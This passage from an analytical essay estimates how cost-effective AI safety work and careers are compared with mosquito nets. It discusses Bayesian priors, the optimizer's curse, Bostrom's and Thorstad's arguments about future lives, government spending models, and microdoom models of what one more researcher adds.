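Under the normal prior, Salamon's estimate has almost no effect on the result. Under the other two, it has a large effect if it is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and a much smaller one if it is typically wrong by a factor of 100. For comparison, the same two priors would raise the estimated cost of saving a life with mosquito nets from $5,500 to between $7,500 and $9,000, if GiveWell's figure is typically within a factor of two. AI safety is therefore much more cost-effective than mosquito nets in the first column, more cost-effective by a smaller margin in the second, and slightly less cost-effective in the third.

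The second column may be the most realistic. If the earlier range of guesses at one person's effect, from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million, covers about two-thirds of the possibilities, the typical error is a factor of about 30. With errors of this size, the 44,000-fold advantage over nets in Salamon's estimate falls to between 1.5 and 5 times. Allowing for optimism among the people making the estimates would shrink it further. Kaas is therefore right that the adjustment doesn't defeat AI safety as a cause, though it does remove most of the apparent advantage, as Karnofsky argues.

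### Karnofsky's answer and his later priorities

Karnofsky replied that he and Kaas disagreed less than the title of Kaas's post suggested. He wrote "I agree, and always have" about the claim that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity. He objected to a charity relying on the size of the stakes when it had no strong case for its own effectiveness. Nick Beckstead commented under the post that GiveWell's research arm already counted global catastrophic risks among its priorities.

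Karnofsky also said that his prior concerned how one action compares with others, rather than the number of lives it saves. Saving a child from malaria may have effects for generations, possibly including a small effect on humanity's survival. If so, ordinary charity also has enormous stakes, and the gap between the two causes is narrower than a count of their direct effects suggests. He denied that assigning a very low probability is always a mistake. Each number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ has a minute chance of being picked at random, yet people believe the result as soon as they hear it. This is a good defence of low priors, but it also helps Kaas's case by showing how quickly ordinary evidence can overcome them.

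Karnofsky later put even less trust in a single calculation. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects the view that, after adjusting a probability for uncertainty, people should simply take the action with the highest expected value. Karnofsky thought people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning.

Karnofsky nevertheless became one of the most important funders of work on AI risk. In 2016, while running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, he made AI risk one of its priorities. Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

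This is consistent with the 2011 argument, which allowed for supporting any cause with good enough evidence. But the argument settles little by itself, since the same person could accept the formula throughout and still move from scepticism about such charities to spending millions on the problem. Because he never wrote the prior down, an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from a new intuition about what is plausible.

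### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate is also suspect because it was chosen for being the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten causes are equally good, and someone estimates the value of each with errors that are as likely to be high as low. The cause with the most favourable error ranks first, so its estimate is almost certainly too high, even though the method has no upward bias for any individual cause.

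If ten causes are equally good and estimates of their impact are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the cause with the highest estimate will usually look about 30 times better than it is. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100, it will look about 1,000 times better. Donors and career-changers who have compared many causes should therefore expect their favourite to do less good than estimated, even if everyone involved was honest and careful.

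The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse means people expect too much from their decisions, not that the decisions are bad. This holds when the estimates are equally reliable, because correcting them all by the same proportion doesn't change their order. When some estimates are much rougher than others, the curse can also lead to worse decisions.

In February 2026, the blogger titotal demonstrated this with simulations in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Each simulated charity had a true effect drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Fifteen "grounded" charities had estimates with a typical error of 50 lives, and fifteen "speculative" ones had a typical error of 200. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of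 the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate.

In the simulations, titotal applies the correction from Karnofsky's post. With a prior mean of zero, it multiplies each estimate by 1 ÷ (1 + (error spread ÷ true spread)²). This factor is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an initial estimate four times as high to rank equally. After the correction, the donor chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two groups about 75% of the time.

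AI safety looks like the speculative group in this simulation, with a very high estimate and a very large error. But the simulation assumes that true effects vary equally in both groups, and the correction depends on how large that variation is relative to the error. If the true effects of speculative charities varied four times as much as those of grounded ones, both groups would get the same correction factor of 0.8, and a speculative charity that ranked first would often belong there. Supporters of AI safety can reasonably argue that this applies to their field, since preventing extinction would do vastly more good than any distribution of bed nets.

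Nobody can check this directly, because measuring the spread of true effects would require a record of what past projects achieved, and health charities have only a partial one. According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse but relies on close scrutiny and specific discounts. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from one experiment. Choosing a discount for AI safety in the same way would require at least one experiment.

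## Bostrom's future populations and the number of lives to count

All the estimates so far count only the 7 or 8 billion people alive at the time. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued for counting far more, because extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent later generations from being born.

Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Lowering existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point", which is one in 100 million, then saves 100 million lives in expectation:

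10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Multiplied by the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves 80.

Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ the most conservative of his estimates, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he put the potential at 10⁵² lives or more. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, so he understated the answer by a factor of ten billion. It is a little worrying that an error this large makes no difference to his conclusion.

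### Why the population swamps the other inputs

Replacing 8 billion lives with 10¹⁶ multiplies the result by 1.25 million. By comparison, the earlier guesses at one person's effect on the risk differ by a factor of a thousand, and the worried and sceptical forecasters' baselines differ by a factor of about 160.

The career that lowers the risk by one in ten million saves 800 lives if we count only people alive today, and a billion if we count 10¹⁶ people. Its value in GiveWell-equivalent dollars rises from $4.4 million to $5.5 trillion. For the donor who could give $800,000 over a lifetime, the safety career comes out ahead if it lowers the risk by more than one in 55 million on the first count, or one in 69 trillion on the second. With the second threshold, a researcher being ten times more or less useful than average is unlikely to change which option is better.

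The comparison is unfair to the donor because it counts the long-term effects of only one of the two options. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives directly saved. The same goes for mosquito nets. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a donation that saves 145 people has a larger indirect effect than direct effect if it changes the total risk by more than one in 69 trillion. Nobody knows whether it does, or in which direction.

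### Which moral views allow each number

Bostrom's figure depends on his stated assumptions that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Philosophers call this the total view. It implies that failing to create a happy person is as great a loss as failing to give an existing person an equally good life.

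The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was by far the one between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years.

Person-affecting views reject this. On the simplest version, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't lose anything. Extinction is then terrible because it kills 8 billion people, but the future lives it prevents don't add to the loss. A related view, neutrality, holds that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse. These views fit the common feeling that nobody has a duty to have children for the children's sake. But they also seem to imply that if everyone painlessly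 chose to have no children, the end of humanity would be no loss apart from its effects on the last generation.

A person-affecting view can still give a large total. If future technology could extend the lives of people now alive to millions of years, as Bostrom thought possible, each of them would lose far more than an ordinary lifetime by dying early.

One can also accept that future people count but give them less weight the later they live. A discount of 1% a year reduces Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to the equivalent of about a billion, fewer than are alive today. Economists often use rates like this, partly because future benefits are uncertain. Caring less about someone merely because they are born later is much harder to justify, and many philosophers think it can't be justified.

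Other views don't quantify how bad extinction would be. Robert Adams regarded the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. That loyalty is a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't make extinction 1.25 million times worse than 8 billion deaths. James Lenman argued that it matters little when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

For someone unsure which view is right, even a small chance that the total view is correct can dominate the estimate. Giving it a 1% chance and averaging the counts yields 10¹⁴ lives, 12,500 times the present population. However, this way of averaging across moral theories is disputed.

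### Total risk and this century's risk

David Thorstad, then also a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but objects to Bostrom's arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that Bostrom's calculation concerns the total risk over a billion years, whereas people today can mostly affect only the risk in their own century.

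Surviving this century secures all 10¹⁶ lives only if humanity also survives the next ten million centuries. At a 10% risk per century, the chance of lasting 200 centuries is below one in a billion. A one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years requires the risk to fall to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). So a seemingly tiny cut in total risk may require every later century to be tens of thousands of times safer than this one.

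A second paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), uses a simple model to value a reduction in this century's risk. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 10% per century. If humanity gets through this century, it has this century's 10 billion lives, a 90% chance of the next 10 billion, an 81% chance of the 10 billion after that, and so on, for an expected total of 100 billion. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million therefore adds 100,000 lives in expectation, whereas multiplying that reduction by 10¹⁶ lives would give 10 billion.

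In general, if v is the number of lives per century, r the risk per century and f the cut in this century's risk:

lives added = f × v ÷ r

If the cut instead removes a millionth of the existing 10%, it adds only 10,000 lives.

The next table keeps 10 billion lives per century and changes only the risk.

| Risk in every century | Expected lives if humanity survives this one | Lives added by cutting this century's risk by one in a million |
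|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 50,000 |
| 10% | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| One in a million | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |

The higher the risk of extinction in every century, the less good it does to reduce this century's risk by a given amount, because the people saved from one catastrophe are more likely to meet another. Pessimism about every century therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction, although pessimists often assume that it strengthens the case.

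The model also makes the dispute about population ethics less important. At a constant 10% risk, humanity's expected future beyond the present century is 90 billion lives, a number that a 2026 career calculator also uses. The same cut in risk saves 8,000 of the people now alive, so counting future people multiplies the answer by about 12. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty about what one researcher achieves.

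Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes disasters in the distant future, and he wrote that anyone estimating the value of preventing one catastrophe must consider the chance of a later one. He expected that chance to be low for an advanced civilisation, partly because it would have settled many planets. But the 10¹⁶ figure leaves out space settlement, so it is less conservative than it looks.

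### The risks that remain, and falling populations

Thorstad's other two objections concern the risks that a project doesn't reduce and the number of people likely to be born. He illustrates the first with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological causes. They assumed that 10¹⁶ years of human life were at stake. If the biological risk is 2% per century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

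If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life, since other disasters may kill the people the spending protects. If the spending also lowers biological risk only in this century rather than in every century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so biosecurity goes from hundreds of times better than these charities to somewhat worse.

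Bostrom based his figure on how many people the Earth could support, which is higher than the number demographers expect to be born. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and a population shrinks in the long run if that average stays below about 2. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction in existential risk of one in 100 million would save 300 people in expectation.

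This objection seems weaker than the others. A projection over thousands of years assumes that no culture, technology or policy ever reverses the decline, and Thorstad acknowledges that the projection may be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the population stays at Bostrom's level for a billion years, the expected number of future lives is at least 10¹⁴. Digital minds might also multiply in ways that human families do not. The risk of later catastrophes is a harder objection to answer, because it limits every kind of population.

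Population growth greatly increases the value of reducing risk, but mostly when the risk is already fairly low. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present-day centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between inventing technologies that can destroy them and learning to control those technologies. If humanity gets through, it may be safe for a very long time.

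A commenter replying to Thorstad on the EA Forum proposed ten centuries with a 10% risk each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. With 10 billion lives per century, the safe period is worth 10¹⁶ lives. Humanity has a 39% chance of surviving the other nine dangerous centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one in a million adds:

10⁻⁶ × 0.39 × 10¹⁶ = 3.9 billion lives

The commenter gave this kind of future at least a 5% chance. That alone makes the cut worth about 190 million lives, which is 1,900 times the answer under constant risk. (The commenter used a smaller population and a smaller cut, and got a total about 3.6 times too high, but the reasoning holds.)

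In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could restore the enormous figures, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. If the dangerous period in the commenter's example lasts 100 centuries instead of ten, the estimate falls from 3.9 billion lives to about 400,000. If it lasts ten centuries but the later risk is 0.1%, the estimate falls to about 4 million. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who has good reason to concentrate on surviving. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did and might as well enjoy the time.

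Thorstad then examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall so far:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and doubts that any familiar improvement is large enough. Even if all nations acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people would have only 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as it has now.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety, as they do on the environment. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model attributes the danger to consumption rather than new technology, and that its result depends on societies spending their money optimally, which they rarely do.
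- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 this century, against one in six for existential risk overall. A hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably reach Mars.

These are good objections, but they leave out the reason that matters most to people in AI safety, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. A well-designed superintelligence could perhaps manage every other risk. Much of the danger from AI may also be confined to a single transition. Thorstad mentions the possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too large a question for the paper.

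Thorstad shows that nobody has made a convincing case that the risk will fall to one in a million, but someone maximising expected value needs only a small chance that it will. A 5% chance is enough, and so is 0.5%. The estimate falls back to near 100,000 lives only if one puts the chance of a future like the commenter's below about one in 40,000, and Thorstad's arguments don't justify that much confidence. They do show that the billions of lives come almost entirely from an assumption about the distant future that the person doing the calculation may never have examined.

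### Counting only people now alive

Some writers argue that work on AI risk can be justified without appealing to the distant future. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated what Americans should pay to reduce that risk purely for their own sake. He started from the value of around $10 million that US government agencies place on preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head of about $85,000.

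Spending can't remove the whole risk, so Jones modeled how much it would remove. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years, no amount of money can eliminate more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Including one future generation the size of the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations that Jones ran with varied inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of them.

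These recommendations are higher than the inputs justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of benefits but only one year of cost. If it counted all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in Jones's main case would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The average across the simulations would also fall.

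The general argument still holds if the risk is higher. In the corrected model, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, optimal spending in the model is about 8.3% of GDP a year, far more than any government spends on reducing the risk. But this result depends on the baseline risk and on a guess about what a year's GDP would achieve. That guess is supported by no more data than the guesses about what one researcher would achieve.

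Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024) for a specific package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They sympathise with concern for the distant future, but think the argument from future lives "overshoots". A government that took it seriously would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would never accept this, but they might well accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety.

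The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Shulman and Thornley judge that it would lower the probability of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years. The resulting benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit five times larger.

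This is a strong argument for government spending, but it doesn't settle what a donor should do. A government that values a life at $7 million should fund many projects that are far less cost-effective than mosquito nets. If we count people in all countries, the package saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. With the more optimistic risk reduction, the cost is up to $16,000 per life, still about three times GiveWell's figure for nets.

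AI safety could be more cost-effective than the package as a whole, because Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for it, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would save present lives more cheaply than nets if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 0.036 percentage points, or about one in 2,750. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the package's 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would come from AI safety.

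## Career models of 2022 and 2023: what one more researcher adds

Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley estimate what one researcher achieves. In 2022, someone deciding whether to pursue a career in AI safety built a table to estimate this, and published it with a spreadsheet where other people could enter their own numbers.

Each column of the table represents a set of opinions about AI and the long-term future, with the least favourable to safety work on the left. The author gave a 10% chance that AI would do most economically useful work better than a very capable person within ten years, 20% within twenty years and 50% within fifty. Many forecasters already expected faster progress. The author deliberately used mostly slow timelines to see how far their own opinions would have to move before the career stopped looking valuable. If they would have to move a long way, the author could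 commit to the career without reconsidering it whenever the news changed.

The career looked poor only to someone who was confident that the field would have plenty of staff, that the field was very unlikely to achieve anything, and that humanity would almost certainly die out soon regardless. The author thought such certainty could not be justified. In all but the first two columns, the career looked worthwhile even to someone who doesn't care whether future people exist. In the second column, it looked worthwhile to anyone who gave a moral theory that values future people more than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

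That last step relies on averaging across moral theories, which is disputed, and on populations so large that they outweigh every other input. A commenter similarly argued that much of the table's result comes from the value of the far future, so it shouldn't lead anyone to choose AI safety over, say, preventing pandemics. The author agreed and said they were comparing AI safety with an ordinary academic career.

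The table also relies on a guess that the field as a whole has a 10% chance of averting disaster where safety work plausibly matters and AI would otherwise go wrong. Like the 30% in Salamon's calculation, this is the estimate of what the work accomplishes, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### From the average to the margin

In the table, one person's chance of making the difference is the 10% divided by the number of people expected to work in the field. With 1,000 people, that would be one in 10,000, before allowing for the chance that dangerous AI never arrives.

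Another commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution, but someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal one. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000.

The author accepted this and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The correction uses an estimate of how much the field would achieve at half its size, and assumes that each additional person contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before. If half the field could achieve 75% of what the whole field achieves, the next person adds about 27% of the average person's contribution. That falls to about 5% if half the field could achieve 90%.

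The commenter had suggested a different repair, which was to think in doublings. Suppose that each doubling of the work done so far removes a fraction x of the remaining risk. Using the number of people n as a rough measure of the work done, one more person then gives:

individual risk reduction ≈ R(n) × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ n

The commenter mentioned values of 5% to 10% for x, which give logarithms of 0.074 and 0.152. With about 1,100 people in the field, roughly its size in September 2025, a newcomer removes between one part in 15,000 and one part in 7,000 of whatever risk exists. That is about 70 to 140 times the one part in a million assumed in the example at the beginning.

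The newcomer lowers the risk by 7 to 14 in a million if the baseline is 10%, and by between one in 12 million and one in 6 million if it is the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%. A sceptic about AI risk who thinks that doubling the field would remove 5% to 10% of the risk should therefore expect a career to have about the effect in the first example, which lowered the risk by one in ten million.

The commenter thought the corrected results might be only a little smaller than the table's. If disaster is likely without any safety work, there is more risk for the field to remove, so each doubling of its size can remove more.

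### A field that keeps growing

The formula overestimates what one more researcher adds if the field will be much larger by the time dangerous AI arrives. An older interactive calculator, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, allows for this by having users estimate the field's eventual size, along with the total risk and the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the field would avert. One user complained that this replaced one confusing question with two others, but later agreed that the method was a real simplification.

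Accounting for the field's growth reduces the expected impact of one more researcher to about a third of the estimate based on the current headcount. The technical side of the field has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If the whole field had always grown at that rate and now had 1,100 people, it would have done roughly 6,000 person-years of work. Eight more years of the same growth would bring the total to about 28,000. Someone who worked through all eight years would contribute 1/3,500 of that total. With a 10% baseline risk and the same 5% to 10% reduction per doubling, they would lower the risk by 2 to 4 in a million.

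This treats a year of work in 2026 as equal to one in 2033. A commenter on the calculator thought early work was worth more per person, since some research has to happen in sequence and adding people later can't speed it up. One of the calculator's creators agreed, but guessed that the effect was less than a factor of ten. A factor of three would cancel the correction for growth.

The calculator's creators also proposed a test of whether an estimate is high enough. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they have a lot of influence over the future, so an equal share is about one in 10 billion. If joining the field has much less than a one in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, there is probably a better way to use that share. Every estimate above passes this test easily, but a career a thousand times less useful than the one in the opening example would too.

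### Three models in microdooms

In 2023, another writer published three simple models that estimate a career's impact in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, which is worth 44 million GiveWell-equivalent dollars.

The first model assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the field removes the same number of percentage points of risk. It supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The reduction achieved by n people is then:

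0.2 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

This is zero for one person and 0.2 for 100,000. The next person adds approximately the slope of the curve:

0.2 ÷ (n × ln(100,000)) = 0.2 ÷ (350 × 11.51) = 0.00005

This is about 50 microdooms (the author gives 49). The ideal size hardly matters, since raising it to a million lowers the estimate only to 41. But the estimate is proportional to the 20 percentage points and inversely proportional to the current headcount.

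Each doubling in this model removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, which is 6% of a 20% risk and so within the commenter's range. But the curve can't be right near its beginning, because it implies that the second person ever to work on AI safety, who doubled the field, averted 12,000 microdooms.

The second model accounts for differences between people. It assumes that the 350 people already in the field have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that 10% of them account for 90% of that reduction. The 35 most effective people would then have averted about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 about 32 each. The author fitted a Pareto distribution, the fat-tailed curve that Kaas used for charities, and reported a median of 31 microdooms and a mean of 286, which is above the 90th percentile of 269.

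The mean of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, so it is an average contribution, which is what the commenter had objected to in the 2022 table. The logarithmic model produces almost the same total for the first 350 people, 10.2 percentage points, or an average of 291 microdooms each. But in that model the 351st person averts only 50, because the marginal contribution is the average divided by ln(n), which is about six for 350 people. If the same correction applies to the median, a typical newcomer averts about 5 microdooms rather than 31.

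The third model assumes that going from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each newcomer contributing equally. Dividing 0.1 by 9,650 gives about 10 microdooms each. The total reduction from the newcomers is larger than in the logarithmic model, where it is only 5.8 points. The estimate for the next person is smaller, because this model spreads the benefit evenly instead of concentrating it on those who arrive first.

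The author concluded that an additional professional averts at least one microdoom in every model. Averting even one would be worth more than most people could ever donate. The author inferred from this that GiveWell would recommend almost only AI safety organisations if it wanted only to save as many lives as possible, but overlooked GiveWell's reasons for distrusting rough estimates.

The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three assume that safety work can lower, or has lowered, the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. They differ only in how they divide that reduction among people. If 100,000 people could lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the 351st person would avert a quarter of a microdoom under the logarithmic model.

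### How many people work on AI safety

The headcount is easier to check than the other inputs, although estimates of it vary too. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) estimates about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research. The logarithmic model gives 87 microdooms if the headcount is 200 and 17 if it is 1,000. Hilton thought about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, and it isn't clear whether the models should count them.

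A later count, from September 2025, arrived at about 1,100 full-time workers by listing organisations and estimating the staff of each. It found about 620 people in technical research and 490 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. With 1,100 people, the logarithmic model gives:

0.2 ÷ (1,100 × 11.51) = 0.000016

That is 16 microdooms, about a third of the original estimate. They correspond to about 126,000 lives, or $690 million in GiveWell-equivalent dollars. If the differences between people are the same as in the second model, the median newcomer averts fewer than two microdooms, worth about $75 million.

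The 2025 count has errors in both directions. It lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It also includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to a staff member, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant. But it leaves out several Chinese groups and most academics who study AI safety outside dedicated organisations. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

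Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the whole field has kept growing by 21% a year, it now has about 1,400 people, and the logarithmic model gives 12 microdooms. The field may well have grown faster, because its training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If 1,100 of those graduates took full-time jobs in AI safety, the field would double from its 2025 size and the estimate would fall to 8.

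### Whether to expect the mean or the median

When a few people do most of the good in a field, a newcomer's estimate of their own impact depends heavily on whether they use the field's mean or its median. The 2022 table's author argued for the mean, because someone who has no idea how good they will be should treat themselves as a random draw from the field, and the expected value of a random draw is the mean.

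This is arithmetically correct, because most of the expected value comes from the small chance of being exceptional. With the 2023 figures, a 10% chance of being among the most effective tenth of researchers contributes 257 of the 286 microdooms.

Most people have some idea how good they will be at research. A second commenter on the table thought a person's likely place in the distribution might be the most important part of the estimate. Someone with published research who can get into a leading PhD programme should expect to do much more than someone without either. In the second model, a person with a 5% chance of reaching the top tenth should expect 159 microdooms, one with a 1% chance 57, and one with no chance 32. So the mean is the right estimate only for someone whose prospects are as good as those of people already in the field.

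Applicants generally can't assume they will get into the field. Many of the fellowships that researchers enter through accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The people in the 2023 models have already passed this kind of selection, so an applicant's expected impact also has to include the likely outcome of never getting a job in AI safety.

A person can learn more by trying the work, and leave if it goes badly. The table came with a recommendation to reassess after entering the field, which makes a trial period more attractive than it looks from the median. If someone could tell after two years whether they were in the top tenth, they would give up two years of another career for a chance at a very productive one. This may be hard to tell in practice, because nobody can observe how many microdooms a paper averted, although researchers can count papers and citations.

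No one has measured how unequal researchers' contributions are. The 2023 author assumed that 10% of people have 90% of the impact, and the commenters who agreed that impact is highly unequal relied on the general pattern in academia, where a few papers get most of the citations. Safety research is probably similar, but the degree of inequality affects the estimate for most researchers. If the top 10% had half the impact instead of 90%, everyone else would avert about 159 microdooms each instead of 32, with no change in the mean.

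### What evidence there is for diminishing returns

The case for logarithmic returns comes mainly from a theoretical argument that Owen Cotton-Barratt set out in essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumes that a field contains many separate problems, some of which take ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much work as the easiest. He also assumes that each level of difficulty has about the same number of problems, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, solving all the problems at one level does about as much good as solving all those at the previous level, but takes ten times as much work. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds roughly the same benefit as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling adds roughly the same benefit as the previous doubling.

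The result doesn't require researchers to choose problems perfectly. Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same pattern whether researchers know everything about the problems or know nothing and work on all of them at once, though returns fall a little more slowly in the second case. In one simulation with 100 problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, where a logarithmic curve would have halved it.

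*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that the familiar version of this argument, in which people work on the easiest or most promising problems first, is largely circular. It gives logarithmic returns because it is assumed that the difficulty or promise of the available problems varies over many orders of magnitude, and it isn't obvious why it should. This is a fair objection to treating the argument as proof, though Cotton-Barratt states the assumption openly.

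Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others. AI safety may be such a field, because a single method for making superintelligent AI safe could be worth more than everything else put together. The very unequal contributions in the second microdoom model might come from such a discovery. If so, the smooth curve of the first model would be a poor guide to what one more researcher adds.

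Evidence from other fields suggests that research has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year shows a similar pattern, although the easiest discoveries being made first may not be the only reason.

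Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under the square-root relationship, a field has to quadruple in size to double its output, but a large field still gains much more from growth than it would under the logarithmic one. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of leading contributors measures progress.

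AI safety is a young field, so a square-root model is worth trying. The next table shows how many microdooms one more person averts under this model, with the linear model for comparison. It still assumes that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

| People already in the field | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 | 17 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 16 | 9.5 | 10 |
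| 5,000 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The shape of the curve mattered a lot in 2023, when the estimates differed by a factor of five. At the 2025 headcount, the estimates are all between 9 and 16, so for someone joining now, the choice of curve matters less than whether the figure of 20 percentage points is roughly right.

All three curves are smooth, but real progress might not be. One commenter on the 2022 table doubted that anyone could write down a realistic curve for research talent. A brilliant researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal within a large organisation, so returns could rise before they fell. Newcomers can also slow a field down. Some established researchers have complained that their research environment got worse as more inexperienced people arrived, and the field is short of senior people to supervise junior ones. A newcomer who needs a lot of supervision adds less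 than any of these curves suggests, and one who can supervise others may add more.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* considers how much doubling the resources spent on a problem can plausibly achieve. It starts from a typical problem, of which a doubling solves about 10%. A problem ten times harder would need a thousand times the resources before people could expect to solve 10% of it. Few problems that are solvable in principle seem that hard, and the essay puts even a Mars colony's chance of success above 10% with a thousand times the resources. At the other extreme, a problem ten times easier than the typical one would be completely solved by a single doubling, and few problems are that easy.

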